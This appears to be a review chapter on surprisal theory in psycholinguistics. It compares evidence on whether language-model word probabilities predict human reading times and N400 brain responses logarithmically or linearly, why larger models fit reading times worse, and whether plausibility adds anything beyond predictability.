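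Only the regression's weights give the size of the effect. In *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Chilean readers of Spanish, each bit of surprisal added 0.0127 to the logarithm of the total time on a word. That is an increase of about 1.3%, or 4 milliseconds on a word that would otherwise take 300. The weights also show the direction of the effect. The gain in prediction doesn't, because adding surprisal would improve the prediction even if people read surprising words faster.

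### Is the link logarithmic or linear?

The regression above assumes that each additional bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. This is a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how a model's probabilities relate to reading times or N400 amplitudes. It matches surprisal theory, but other linking hypotheses are possible.

If readers instead prepare for upcoming words in proportion to their probability, difficulty is linear in probability rather than in surprisal. A word with a probability of 0.5 gets half the maximum preparation, and a word with a probability of 0.01 gets almost none. A drop in probability from 1 to 0.5 therefore has ten times the effect of a drop from 0.1 to 0.05. With a logarithmic link, as Wong and colleagues note, the two drops have the same effect.

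Smith and Levy (2013) found a logarithmic relationship between word probability and reading time that held over six orders of magnitude of probability. They used two sets of reading times for natural text and took word probabilities from a language model. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, objected that this model used only the two preceding words and that its probabilities correlate at about 0.8 with word frequency. Frequency is known to have a logarithmic effect on reading, so a poorly measured frequency effect could be mistaken for a logarithmic effect of predictability.

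To avoid this confound, Brothers and Kuperberg put each of 216 words into three sentences that made it more or less predictable. "Glasses", for example, came after "she has to wear" in sentences about terrible vision, looking different and an adamant mother. The average cloze probabilities were 91%, 20% and 1%. If reading time depends linearly on cloze probability, the step from 91% to 20% should slow readers nearly four times as much as the step from 20% to 1%. If the relationship is logarithmic, the second step should have about twice the effect of the first, because surprisal rises by 4.3 bits rather than 2.2. The self-paced reading times of 216 people fitted the linear pattern, as did the results of a picture-naming experiment and a combined analysis of eight earlier eye-tracking studies.

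The largest test since then supports the logarithmic link. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, combined six datasets of natural reading with over 2.2 million data points, covering self-paced reading, the Maze task and eye tracking. They took probabilities from five language models and fitted a flexible regression that could find a curve of any shape. They also compared fixed shapes on held-out data, using raw probability and surprisal raised to powers from ½ to 2. Plain surprisal performed best and raw probability worst. The flexible regression did no better than a straight line in surprisal.

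The exact curve is less certain. Surprisal raised to powers close to 1 often fitted almost as well, and probabilities from GPT-3 favoured surprisal squared. Shain and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have seen the texts in training, which would make its surprisal too low, especially for the most surprising words.

*Are word predictability effects really linear?* (2024) reanalyzed Brothers and Kuperberg's data. Reading times were linearly related to cloze probability, as they had reported, but logarithmically related to GPT-2's probabilities for the same words. The two estimates ranked the items quite differently, with a correlation of 0.55. For example, nearly everyone in a cloze task continues "Before proposing to his girlfriend he would need a" with "ring", but GPT-2 also assigns a high probability to "passport", and a reader could easily imagine a story in which it fits.

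Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, tracked people's eyes as they read Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences. A word's predictability had a logarithmic link to the first fixation on the word and to first-pass reading time, and apparently also to the chance of skipping it. Buggy and colleagues reported that the pattern was clearest with GPT-2's probabilities, which can distinguish between very unlikely words. The logarithmic link now has the better evidence for reading times, but the reanalysis shows that the shape of the link depends on the source of the probabilities as well as on how people read.

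### A different curve for the N400

In *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, Szewczyk and Federmeier (2021) reanalysed N400 recordings from 138 people using probabilities from GPT-2. Surprisal predicted the N400 even among words that almost nobody had supplied in a cloze task. Adding raw probability improved the prediction, so they proposed that the N400 depends on word probability both logarithmically and linearly.

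They attribute the linear part to prediction of a particular word and the logarithmic part to its meaning. On this account, a word's meaning consists of many features, and the word's probability is the product of the features' probabilities. If each feature makes its own small contribution to the N400, the sum of these contributions behaves like the logarithm of that product.

Michaelov and Bergen found that a single curve could explain nearly as much as surprisal and probability together. They calculated surprisal with 37 language models, raised it to powers from 0.1 to 2 and compared the fits by AIC. The best single predictor overall was surprisal to the power 0.6. For improbable words, this curve rises more slowly than surprisal but, unlike raw probability, still distinguishes between them. In 27 of 30 combinations of language model and dataset, it accounted for everything that surprisal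 and probability explained.

The evidence is too mixed to treat the exponent as a constant of the brain. Surprisal^0.6 beat plain surprisal by 5 to 14 AIC points on three datasets, plain surprisal won by 4.4 on another, and two showed no substantial difference. Five of the six datasets also draw largely on the same sentences. The sixth, which has the most participants (334), is the one that favoured plain surprisal.

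No existing theory predicts an exponent of 0.6 either. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that the nonlinear relationship may be between the model's probabilities and people's expectations, rather than between those expectations and the N400. Their suggestion is supported by their finding that surprisal^0.6 correlated more closely with cloze probability than either surprisal or raw probability did.

### What the shapes imply for implausible words

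The links differ most for words with very low probabilities, which include nearly all implausible words. The table below scales each link so that a drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.001 has a predicted effect of 100, then shows the predicted effect of a further drop to 0.000001.

| Link | From 0.5 to 0.001 | From 0.001 to 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in probability | 100 | 0.2 |
| Half linear, half logarithmic | 100 | 56 |
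| Surprisal^0.6 | 100 | 69 |
| Surprisal (logarithmic) | 100 | 111 |
| Surprisal^(4/3) | 100 | 159 |

A linear link predicts nearly the same response to "window" and "straw" after "he knocked on the". If people respond differently to the two words, something other than predictability must be responsible, and plausibility is an obvious candidate. With a logarithmic link, predictability alone could produce a large difference. A model's mistakes also matter more, because wrongly ranking two very improbable words can lead to a predicted difference of many milliseconds in the wrong direction.

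But the evidence for the shape comes mostly from sensible text. Shain and colleagues leave the top and bottom tenth of surprisal values out of their main curves, and the unexpected endings in Szewczyk and Federmeier's first dataset were chosen to be plausible, so applying either result to senseless sentences is an extrapolation. Szewczyk and Federmeier mention a reason to doubt it for reading times. First-pass times are not disproportionately longer on truly anomalous words than on merely unexpected ones, although the anomalous words presumably have far higher surprisal.

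### Choices that can change the result

**Tokens and word boundaries.** GPT-2 splits "crowbar" into "crow" and "bar", so its probability for the token "crow" includes cases where the word turns out to be "crowbar". Unless this is corrected, surprisal is too low for words that also begin longer words, and a normal human response to them may look too large. Szewczyk and Federmeier corrected their probabilities for this.

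Spaces cause a related problem, because GPT-2 normally attaches the space to the start of the next word. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, using eye-tracking data from 46 readers of English. Surprisal significantly improved predictions of first-fixation times when they counted the space after a word as part of that word, but not when they counted it as part of the next word. For first-pass and total reading times, surprisal helped under both schemes, so the choice matters most where surprisal's effect is weak.

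Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and a model's tokens can cross the word boundaries in an eye-tracking dataset. Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring words until the boundaries matched. First-pass times for merged words can't be recovered from the separate times, so they had to leave merged words out of the first-pass analysis, which removed 22% of the units in one collection. This biases the first-pass results toward text that the model and the dataset divide in the same way.

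**Spillover.** Kuribayashi and colleagues, who also tested surprisal from models' internal layers, included the surprisal of the two previous words in both regressions, with and without the current word's surprisal. Their gain counts only the effect that appears on the word itself. This understates the influence of surprisal in self-paced reading, where much of the delay appears on later words, and makes the Maze task look better by comparison. *Beyond Static and Linear* adds the previous word's surprisal only to the regression that includes the current word's surprisal, so delayed effects count toward the gain. But its baseline includes the previous word's reading time, which may already contain some of the slowing that surprisal caused. Leaving out spillover terms can bias the result in either direction, because the regression then attributes one word's delay to the next word.

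Shain and colleagues used a regression that estimated how a word's influence changes over time, for instance how much it still slows the reader 500 milliseconds later. This meant they didn't have to choose a fixed number of previous words to include. More conventional regressions gave similar results, so their conclusion about the logarithmic link doesn't seem to depend on this method.

**Averaging over people.** Suppose the 10,000 observations in invented study A come from 25 people who each read the same 400 words. Averaging over the readers leaves 400 data points and, if the noise is independent between readers, cuts the scatter from 100 milliseconds to 20. Surprisal still adds 4 milliseconds per bit, but the average gain rises about twentyfold, from 0.007 to 0.15. Kuribayashi and colleagues average this way, while Kiegeland and colleagues keep each reader's times separate, so their gains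 are on different scales. Averaging also hides differences between people, so an effect that comes from a few very sensitive readers looks the same as one that everybody shares.

Most researchers leave skipped words out of the analysis. In Zhu and colleagues' three collections, between 45% and 60% of the possible observations were skipped or missing. People skip predictable words more often, so leaving them out removes many of the cases in which prediction helped most. This probably makes the effect of predictability look smaller than it is. Entering skipped words as zero milliseconds would combine whether a reader looks at a word with how long they look at it. Buggy and colleagues kept the information about skipping by analysing it as a separate outcome.

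**Frequency and context.** If word frequency is poorly controlled, part of its effect can be misattributed to surprisal, since rare words also tend to be surprising. Kiegeland and colleagues point out that a widely used frequency list ignores punctuation, and they avoid the mismatch by estimating frequencies from text that the language model itself generates. Giving the model too little context can also make people look less sensitive to predictability than they are. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, the standardised effect of surprisal fell from 0.073 when the model had the previous 20 words to 0.050 when it had only three.

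Natural passages provide a reading time for almost every word and cover a wide range of word probabilities. But a word's predictability, frequency and length vary together in these passages, and regression can only partly separate their effects. Brothers and Kuperberg argue that errors in measuring one can inflate or distort the apparent effect of another. Popular passages may also be in a model's training data, which would lower the model's surprisal for text that the human readers had not seen before.

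Constructed sentences let researchers keep the critical word the same and change only what comes before it, so the word's length and frequency can't explain the result. But these experiments use few sentences, often with only one useful word each, and present a mix of contexts that readers rarely meet elsewhere. An experiment full of highly predictable endings may encourage people to guess ahead, which would exaggerate the benefit of prediction. Constructed sentences are still hard to avoid in research on plausibility because ordinary text contains so few senseless ones. A study can also combine constructed sentences with ordinary text. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) fits the regression to ordinary sentences and uses it to predict reading times for garden-path sentences.

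## How well do model probabilities predict reading times?

People generally read a word more slowly when a language model gives it a higher surprisal. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) found this effect smallest in Hebrew and larger in Dutch, Russian, Greek and Italian. But surprisal only weakly predicts how long one person will spend on one word. Zhu and colleagues found that in a collection of Chinese news reports, its correlation was at most 0.09 with first-pass reading time and 0.23 with total reading time, although correlations in English are much higher.

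Researchers disagree more about which models predict reading times best. Until about 2020, the models that were best at guessing the next word also seemed to be best at predicting reading times. Since then, larger and longer-trained models have often fitted reading times worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling.

### Better models, better fit

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better prediction. It is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal in bits, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to the surprisal of a word drawn from 50 equally likely options.

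In *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times*, Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) compared seven models trained on about 0.8 billion words of news. Four were n-gram models, and the fifth was an LSTM, a neural network that processes one word at a time and keeps a compressed record of the earlier words. The other two averaged the probabilities of the LSTM and the 5-gram model. The reading data were first-pass times from the Dundee Corpus, in which ten people read newspaper editorials.

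| Model | Perplexity | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2-gram | 291 | 151 |
| 3-gram | 191 | 218 |
| 4-gram | 172 | 224 |
| 5-gram | 169 | 228 |
| LSTM | 113 | 231 |
| LSTM and 5-gram, equal weights | 76 | 280 |
| LSTM and 5-gram, best weights | 73 | 284 |

Perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in the gain. The exception was the LSTM, which predicted text much better than the 5-gram model but predicted reading times hardly any better. This was an early hint that phrase counts might capture something about reading that neural networks do not.

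Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, tested more than two dozen models on three sets of reading times and again found that models with lower perplexity generally fitted better. Their models included transformers, the type of network behind GPT, which can draw directly on every earlier word in the text. N-gram models again fitted better than expected from their perplexity. With small training sets, n-gram models fitted the Dundee data better than neural models with half their perplexity. Wilcox and colleagues also scored the models on 34 tests of grammar, but after allowing for perplexity, they found no significant relationship between these scores and the fit to reading times.

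### The reversal

The first clear exception came from Japanese. In *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) trained 111 models in English and 111 in Japanese, varying the type of network, the amount of text and the length of training. In English, the rank correlation between perplexity and fit to reading times was −0.87, so models that predicted the text better also tended to predict reading times better. In Japanese, this held only for models with a perplexity above 400. Below 400, the correlation was +0.53, so models that predicted the text better tended to predict reading times worse. The Japanese data included only about 6,000 reading times, compared with 215,000 in English, and recorded times for whole phrases instead of words.

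The same pattern later appeared in English with larger models. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used go-past times from the Dundee Corpus and self-paced reading times from the Natural Stories Corpus, for which 181 people read ten stories. In every family and on both datasets, the fit to reading times worsened with each increase in model size.

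Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested eight Pythia models at different points in training to find where the trend reverses. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order. The fit to reading times improved until about two billion training tokens, then declined until training ended at about 300 billion. At the peak, model size made no systematic difference. By the end, the smallest model fit best, and the fit worsened with each increase in size. Oh and Schuler also trained several even smaller models, and the very smallest ones never reached a good fit.

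This largely reconciles the English findings. Goodkind and Bicknell trained on 0.8 billion words and Wilcox and colleagues on at most 42 million tokens, so both studies were in the range where more training still improves predictions of reading times. The two-billion-token threshold is not universal, since the Japanese reversal appeared with a training set of only about 146 million tokens. Oh and Schuler also left word frequency out of their regressions, and they acknowledge that including it might move the peak.

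### Does it hold across languages and measures?

Inverse scaling is now well established in English and appears in self-paced reading, first-pass times and go-past times. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 models of up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral models, on the eye movements of 360 people reading newspaper articles. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, was the best predictor overall.

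Inverse scaling, where larger models predict reading times worse than smaller ones, occurs even when the models haven't seen the test passages during training. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two large training sets for the passages in five popular reading-time datasets and found that long overlaps were rare. They then trained three models, of 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on about 21 billion tokens that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage. The larger models still predicted reading times worse on all five datasets. When the models were also trained on the test passages, the gap between large and small models grew, so leaked text can exaggerate inverse scaling.

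Results are less consistent outside English. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues published the most controlled test so far in a language other than English. They trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and compared them on three eye-tracking collections: a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. The table gives the average gain late in training for three of the five sizes. The gains are comparable only within a row.

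| Collection | Measure | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | First-pass time | 990 | 1,206 | 1,322 |
| Novel | Total time | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News | First-pass time | 221 | 227 | 170 |
| News | Total time | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia | First-pass time | 99 | 81 | 28 |
| Encyclopedia | Total time | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models fitted reading times better on every measure for the novel, but the largest model was the worst on every measure for the encyclopedia passages. Results for the news reports were mixed. The largest model's gain in fit was 42% smaller than the smallest model's for first-fixation duration, but slightly larger for total reading time. Zhu and colleagues point to an earlier multilingual study by de Varda and Marelli, in which larger models also did worse on early eye-movement measures and better on late ones.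 This split isn't general either, because the largest model did worst on both early and late measures for the encyclopedia passages.

Genre alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the collections, because inverse scaling does appear in the Ghent Eye-Tracking Corpus (GECO), for which people read an English detective novel by Agatha Christie. Genre may still contribute, but the study includes only one novel, so the effect of genre can't be separated from the effects of that collection's other features. Nobody has yet explained why the results for the Chinese novel differ.

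Inverse scaling is therefore a strong tendency in English but only occasional in other languages. It is also specific to reading times, since larger models predict N400 responses better. The proposed explanations differ on what large models do that readers don't.

### Superhuman memory

Oh and Linzen argue that large models remember too much, both of their training text and of the text in front of them.

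One example of how training text affects prediction is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo." A reader who knows where Presley was born can anticipate the last word, but many readers never learned it or have forgotten it, so "Tupelo" surprises them. A large model has probably learned this fact from its training text. English-speaking children experience at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and much of a typical training set is factual material such as Wikipedia. The same applies to set phrases such as "spill the beans", which models learn from many more dialects and registers than any one person knows.

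A model that has learned a person's birthplace tends to concentrate its probability on that city. A reader who doesn't know the birthplace can still expect a city, which makes any plausible city easier to read. Oh and Linzen suspect that people's predictions are generally more spread out than models' are.

Some evidence supports this account. Oh and Schuler found that proper names were among the words their regressions got most wrong, in both datasets and all three model families. People read names more slowly than expected from surprisal, and the gap grew with model size. Škrjanec and Demberg, whose study Oh and Linzen cite, gave models extra training on textbooks in subjects such as biology and physics. A moderate amount improved predictions of how experts in those subjects read, but too much made the predictions worse.

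Inverse scaling persisted when the test passages were removed from the training text, which suggests that it does not depend on models reciting those passages from memory. Oh and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on rare words because they learn more complex associations between words, not because they memorise exact sequences. Factual knowledge could still play a role, because a model can learn that Presley came from Tupelo from many other sentences.

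The other half of the argument is that a transformer has better access than a human reader to earlier parts of the text. It keeps a representation of every earlier word in its context window, and these representations don't fade with time. If a story mentions onions and returns to them thousands of words later, the model can use the first mention to predict the second, while a reader may have forgotten the first.

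Surprisal can fail to predict reading times when people reread a passage. Gruteke Klein and colleagues had people read ten articles and then reread two of them. When the model received only the preceding text of the current paragraph, its surprisal still predicted second-reading times, though less well than first-reading times. When the model also received the earlier presentation, as the readers had, surprisal fell to nearly zero on every word and no longer predicted reading times. Readers evidently did not remember the passage word for word. In a related experiment, Vaidya and colleagues found that people guessing each word of a repeated passage were far less accurate than language models. They traced much of the models' advantage to induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current sequence and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

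This is convincing evidence that transformers and people remember recent text differently, but it doesn't by itself explain inverse scaling. The main analyses in the repeated-reading study used Pythia-70M, the model that fitted ordinary reading best. If even that model can copy a repeated passage almost perfectly, this ability can't explain why the worst-fitting models do worse. For differences in memory to explain inverse scaling, larger models would have to make better use of earlier text in ordinary passages, where little is repeated word for word.

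### Rare words

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested 25 models from four families on four sets of English reading times, sorting the words into five equal groups by frequency. In all four datasets, the small models' advantage over large ones in predicting reading times was greatest for the rarest fifth of words. Large models gave those words much lower surprisal than small models did, so regressions using the large models' surprisal predicted reading times that were too short.

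An invented example shows how errors on rare words spread to common ones. Suppose that a name slows readers by 40 milliseconds and "would" slows them by 8. A small model gives the two words 10 bits and 2 bits, so a rate of 4 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. A larger model predicts the name better and gives it only 6 bits, while "would" stays at 2. At the same rate, the regression predicts a slowdown of 24 milliseconds for the name, which is too short. Raising the rate corrects that prediction but makes the one for "would" too long. In real data, Oh and Schuler likewise found that regressions based on larger models underestimated reading times for nouns and adjectives and overestimated them for words such as modal verbs and conjunctions.

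The fit to reading times peaks at about two billion training tokens because of the order in which models learn to predict words. In the Pythia snapshots, models of all sizes learned to predict common words first. Their surprisal for rarer words then began to fall, which improved the fit until step 1,000 (about two billion tokens). From step 2,000, large models kept improving on rare words while small ones slowed down, and the errors in predicted reading time grew again, fastest for the large models.

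Oh and colleagues also tested whether larger models predict rare words better because they make more use of distant context. They limited each Pythia model to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens and recalculated its surprisal for the rarest words. Surprisal rose more in the larger models, so they had been relying more on distant context. But even with only nine tokens, the larger models still predicted rare words better than the smaller ones. Their advantage therefore comes partly from better use of distant text and partly from stronger associations between nearby words.

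Word frequency helps identify where larger models fit reading times poorly, but it is less useful for explaining why. Some facts involve rare words, such as "Tupelo", so a model that remembers more facts will also predict more rare words. Oh and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. Rare words may be slow to read because they are rare, however predictable they are, and small models may fit better because their surprisal still contains some of that frequency effect. Alternatively, frequency effects may really be effects of predictability, which large models fail to capture because they predict rare words better than any person could. Inverse scaling appeared even though the baseline regressions already included word frequency, which weakens the idea that small models fit better only because their surprisal makes up for a missing frequency term.

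### Short phrases

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect simple statistics about neighbouring words. They argue this partly because the eyes often leave a word before the reader can have fully interpreted what came before it. During training, neural networks' probabilities come to resemble word frequencies, then two-word statistics, then three-word statistics. In the Pythia models, the resemblance to two- and three-word statistics peaks at around step 1,000, which is also when the models fit reading times best. On this account, later training makes the models worse at predicting reading times because their probabilities become less like n-gram statistics.

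*Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) had already shown that two-word and three-word probabilities improved predictions of eye movements even when the regression included word frequency and surprisal based on the full context.

Michaelov and Levy ran three experiments. In the first, which used no neural networks, they calculated n-gram surprisal from six collections of text, the largest containing trillions of tokens. They compared it with average reading times for 2,449 words in the Provo Corpus, for which 470 people read 55 short passages. Word frequency and two-word surprisal generally had the highest correlations with reading time, and the correlation was weaker for each longer n-gram. More text very slightly strengthened the correlations for word frequency and two-word surprisal, so these measures showed no inverse scaling. The correlations for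 three-word and longer n-grams tended to weaken with more text.

In the second experiment, they turned to ten Pythia models at many points in training. For each snapshot, they calculated how closely its surprisal correlated with n-gram surprisal, and how closely it correlated with reading times in Provo. They then checked whether the two figures rose and fell together. The third experiment repeated the analysis with two more families of models, Open GPT-2 and Gemstone, and added data from GECO, in which 14 people read the whole novel. The results for first-pass time were as follows:

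| Models | Reading data | Word frequency | Two-word surprisal | Three-word surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Pythia | GECO | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Open GPT-2 | GECO | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A value of 0.99 means that the snapshots closest to two-word statistics were almost exactly the ones that best fit human reading times, not that n-grams predict reading times almost perfectly. In Pythia and Open GPT-2, resemblance to plain word frequency was a much poorer guide, so these models' fit depends on something more than frequency. The Gemstone results don't show whether frequency alone could explain the fit. For the first fixation and total time, three-word surprisal often did best.

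These high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because resemblance to n-grams and fit to reading times both rise early in training and fall later. Any other property that peaked at the same time would also correlate strongly with the fit. The analysis also used plain correlations with reading time, without first accounting for word length and frequency, so its results partly reflect the fact that people read rare words slowly.

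Michaelov and Levy limit their claim to ordinary text and mainly to first-pass time. They don't claim that n-grams explain every effect of context, and they accept that distant words can influence reading. They also found that the best neural models correlated slightly better with reading times than the n-grams did. The networks might estimate the probabilities of rare phrases better, or they might capture something else that matters to readers, such as how related two words are in meaning.

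Zhu and colleagues tested the idea more strictly by comparing how closely models resembled n-grams with how much they improved reading-time predictions over a baseline that included word length and frequency. Training snapshots closer to three-word statistics gave larger gains for the news reports at every model size, but smaller gains for the novel in every model above 14 million parameters. The largest model moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount in both collections. Yet from its peak to the end of training, it lost 24% to 41% of its gain for the news reports, depending on the measure, and only 1% to 3% for the novel. Moving away from n-grams is evidently not enough to worsen the fit. However, the n-gram counts came from Wikipedia and may have suited the novel poorly.

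Experiments that shorten a model's context give mixed results. Oh and Linzen cite several in which models fitted English reading times better when they were given only a few recent words or gave recent words more weight. But in *From Exposure to Expectation*, a shorter context weakened the effect of surprisal. Three words were still enough for surprisal to improve on predictions from word frequency and length, as the n-gram account predicts.

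### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations overlap in ordinary text, where a rare word is often also a name, part of a fact and part of an uncommon phrase, but they make different predictions about specific words.

If the mismatch arises because readers lack knowledge that the model has, it should vary from person to person. People who know where Presley was born should read "Tupelo" about as easily as a large model's surprisal predicts, and everyone else should read it more slowly. Explanations based on word frequency or n-grams predict no such difference, because the word and its neighbours are the same for both groups. Oh and Linzen describe the existing evidence for their account as observational and preliminary. They propose collecting reading times for factual sentences, along with a questionnaire about what each reader knows.

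If readers forget the text itself, the mismatch between model probabilities and reading times should grow with distance from the earlier text. A character's name should be easy to read soon after its last mention and harder many pages later, while a transformer's probability for it stays high. Oh and Linzen suggest varying the amount of text between mentions, or the length of a list that readers have to remember. An n-gram account predicts no benefit from any mention more than a few words back. But people read a text faster the second time, so n-grams can't fully explain repeated reading.

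The word "Presley" after "Elvis" separates the effect of word frequency from that of n-gram probability. The surname is rare but predictable from the word before it, so a two-word model and a large language model both give it a high probability. If reading times follow n-gram probabilities, people should read it quickly. If rarity slows readers regardless of context, they should take longer over it than over an equally predictable common word. Oh and Schuler cite earlier evidence that people process names such as "Elvis Presley" more slowly than descriptions such as "a singer", which favours rarity or some other difficulty specific to names.

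The n-gram account also predicts that a word will take the same time to read whenever the few words before it are the same. Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences contradict the strictest version of this prediction. In the three "glasses" sentences, the last four words of context were identical, so a model limited to those words gives "glasses" the same surprisal each time. Yet first-pass times in Buggy and colleagues' eye-tracking study varied with the wider context. Michaelov and Levy's claim, however, is about ordinary text, which they say is written to be coherent and not to create particular difficulties for the reader. A fairer test would use short phrases that recur in different places in novels or news reports, and check whether first-pass times on the last word differ where a large model's surprisal does.

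## How much of the N400 does word probability explain?

Surprisal predicts both reading times and the size of the N400. Some researchers argue that plausibility and semantic association affect the N400 only because they make a word more or less predictable. The first evidence for this came from ordinary sentences in novels.

### Six brain responses, one effect

In *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words*, Frank, Otten and colleagues (2015) recorded brain activity from 24 people as they read 205 sentences from three little-known novels, one word at a time. The sentences contained no grammatical errors or senseless words. The surprisals came from n-gram models, recurrent neural networks (the type that includes the LSTM) and grammars that assign probabilities to sentence structures.

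The researchers also calculated the surprisal of each word's part of speech (such as noun or verb) and entropy reduction, which is how much a word reduces uncertainty about the rest of the sentence.

In one study, researchers tested whether measures such as surprisal and entropy reduction predicted six voltage shifts, including the N400 and the P600. Because some of the many combinations would correlate by chance, they searched for effects in 12 of the participants and tested what they found on the other 12. Of the four possible effects in the first group, only the link between higher surprisal and a larger N400 held in the second. Entropy reduction and part-of-speech surprisal did not reliably predict any of the six shifts, although earlier studies had found that both predict reading times.

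The effect was small. A rise of one standard deviation in surprisal enlarged the N400 by about 0.2 microvolts, and the N400 differed by about 1 microvolt across the whole range of surprisal. By comparison, experiments that vary the last word of specially written sentences typically find differences of about 4 microvolts. Content words accounted for most or all of the effect, and there was no reliable effect for function words such as "the" and "of". Surprisal from the grammars explained nothing beyond what the other two kinds of model explained.

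### Model probabilities against human guesses

N400 researchers had long measured predictability with cloze probability, which some had found to correlate at 0.9 or more with the average size of a word's N400. In *So Cloze yet so Far*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) asked whether language models could predict N400 size better than cloze probability, using recordings from 334 people in nine British laboratories.

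They made the comparison as favourable to cloze as they could. The original experiment was designed to vary cloze probability, and they removed every word that nobody had guessed, which left 15,551 responses to words in 94 sentences. They converted the cloze probabilities to surprisal and gave every model only the words before the critical one, as in the cloze task.

The table shows how much each measure improved the prediction of the N400, given as a likelihood-ratio statistic (twice the gain in log-likelihood). For a single added predictor, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

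| Source of surprisal | Improvement on its own | Did adding human cloze help? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 40.8 | No |
| RoBERTa | 37.8 | No |
| ALBERT | 35.9 | No |
| BERT | 30.8 | Yes |
| Human cloze | 29.4 | – |
| GPT-2 | 26.3 | Yes |
| Transformer-XL | 19.2 | Yes |
| JRNN (recurrent network) | 17.3 | Yes |
| GRNN (smaller recurrent network) | 6.4 | Yes |

The three best models made human guesses redundant, while their own surprisal still improved a regression that already contained cloze.

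GPT-3's advantage over cloze may arise partly because cloze records only each person's unhurried first choice. Sampling error may also contribute. Each cloze probability came from 30 people, so a word with a true probability of 0.5 would typically score between 0.41 and 0.59. A much larger cloze sample might therefore narrow the gap.

### Does plausibility add anything?

If the N400 depends only on predictability, plausibility ratings should not improve a regression that already includes a good measure of predictability. Michaelov and colleagues tested this in the experiment with the vacation sentences. Fifty people read sentences built from 125 openings, each with four possible endings. For "It's hard to admit when one is…", the endings were "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" and "screened".

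| Ending | Example | Mean cloze probability | Mean rating (1 = very plausible, 5 = very implausible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | wrong | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| Related to the expected word | incorrect | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Unrelated but plausible | lonely | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Implausible | screened | 0% | 4.3 |

The researchers also measured how similar each ending was to the words before it. They took word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, from two standard collections, GloVe and fastText. They averaged the vectors of the context words and calculated the cosine of the angle between that average, c, and the vector of the final word, w:

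similarity = (c · w) / (|c| |w|)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Unlike surprisal, this score doesn't depend on predicting the next word or on word order. The researchers calculated the similarity between each ending and the expected ending in the same way.

They then predicted the N400 on individual trials, without averaging over people or sentences. The table again shows likelihood-ratio statistics.

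| Predictor | Improvement on its own | Improvement when added to GPT-3 surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 surprisal | 126.6 | – |
| Plausibility rating | 114.5 | 1.9 |
| Similarity to the context (fastText) | 49.1 | 0.4 |
| Similarity to the context (GloVe) | 30.6 | 0.4 |
| Cloze probability | 31.6 | Not reported |
| Similarity to the expected word (fastText) | Not reported | 4.3 |
| Similarity to the expected word (GloVe) | Not reported | 4.0 |

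Plausibility ratings predicted the N400 very well, but they did not detectably improve a regression that already included GPT-3's surprisal. They did improve regressions that combined cloze probability with similarity to the context. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that effects of plausibility and relatedness can be reduced to predictability. They argue that ratings looked important in earlier work because they were a proxy for the probabilities of very unlikely words, which cloze cannot measure.

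Plausibility ratings don't fully account for the effect of surprisal. The published figures imply that adding surprisal to a regression that already contains plausibility ratings would improve the fit by about 14 (126.6 + 1.9 − 114.5). This makes sense because "wrong" and "lonely" are about equally plausible endings, but one is more predictable than the other.

The data still don't fully support this conclusion. GPT-3's surprisal correlated with the plausibility ratings at 0.85, which left little for the ratings to explain on their own. A high correlation can also mean that surprisal predicts the N400 partly because it reflects plausibility. To separate the two, researchers need sentences in which probability and plausibility conflict, such as those in which models score "medication" above "guest" as the discoverer of a cure. Experiments in German have also challenged the idea that the N400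 can be reduced to word probability.

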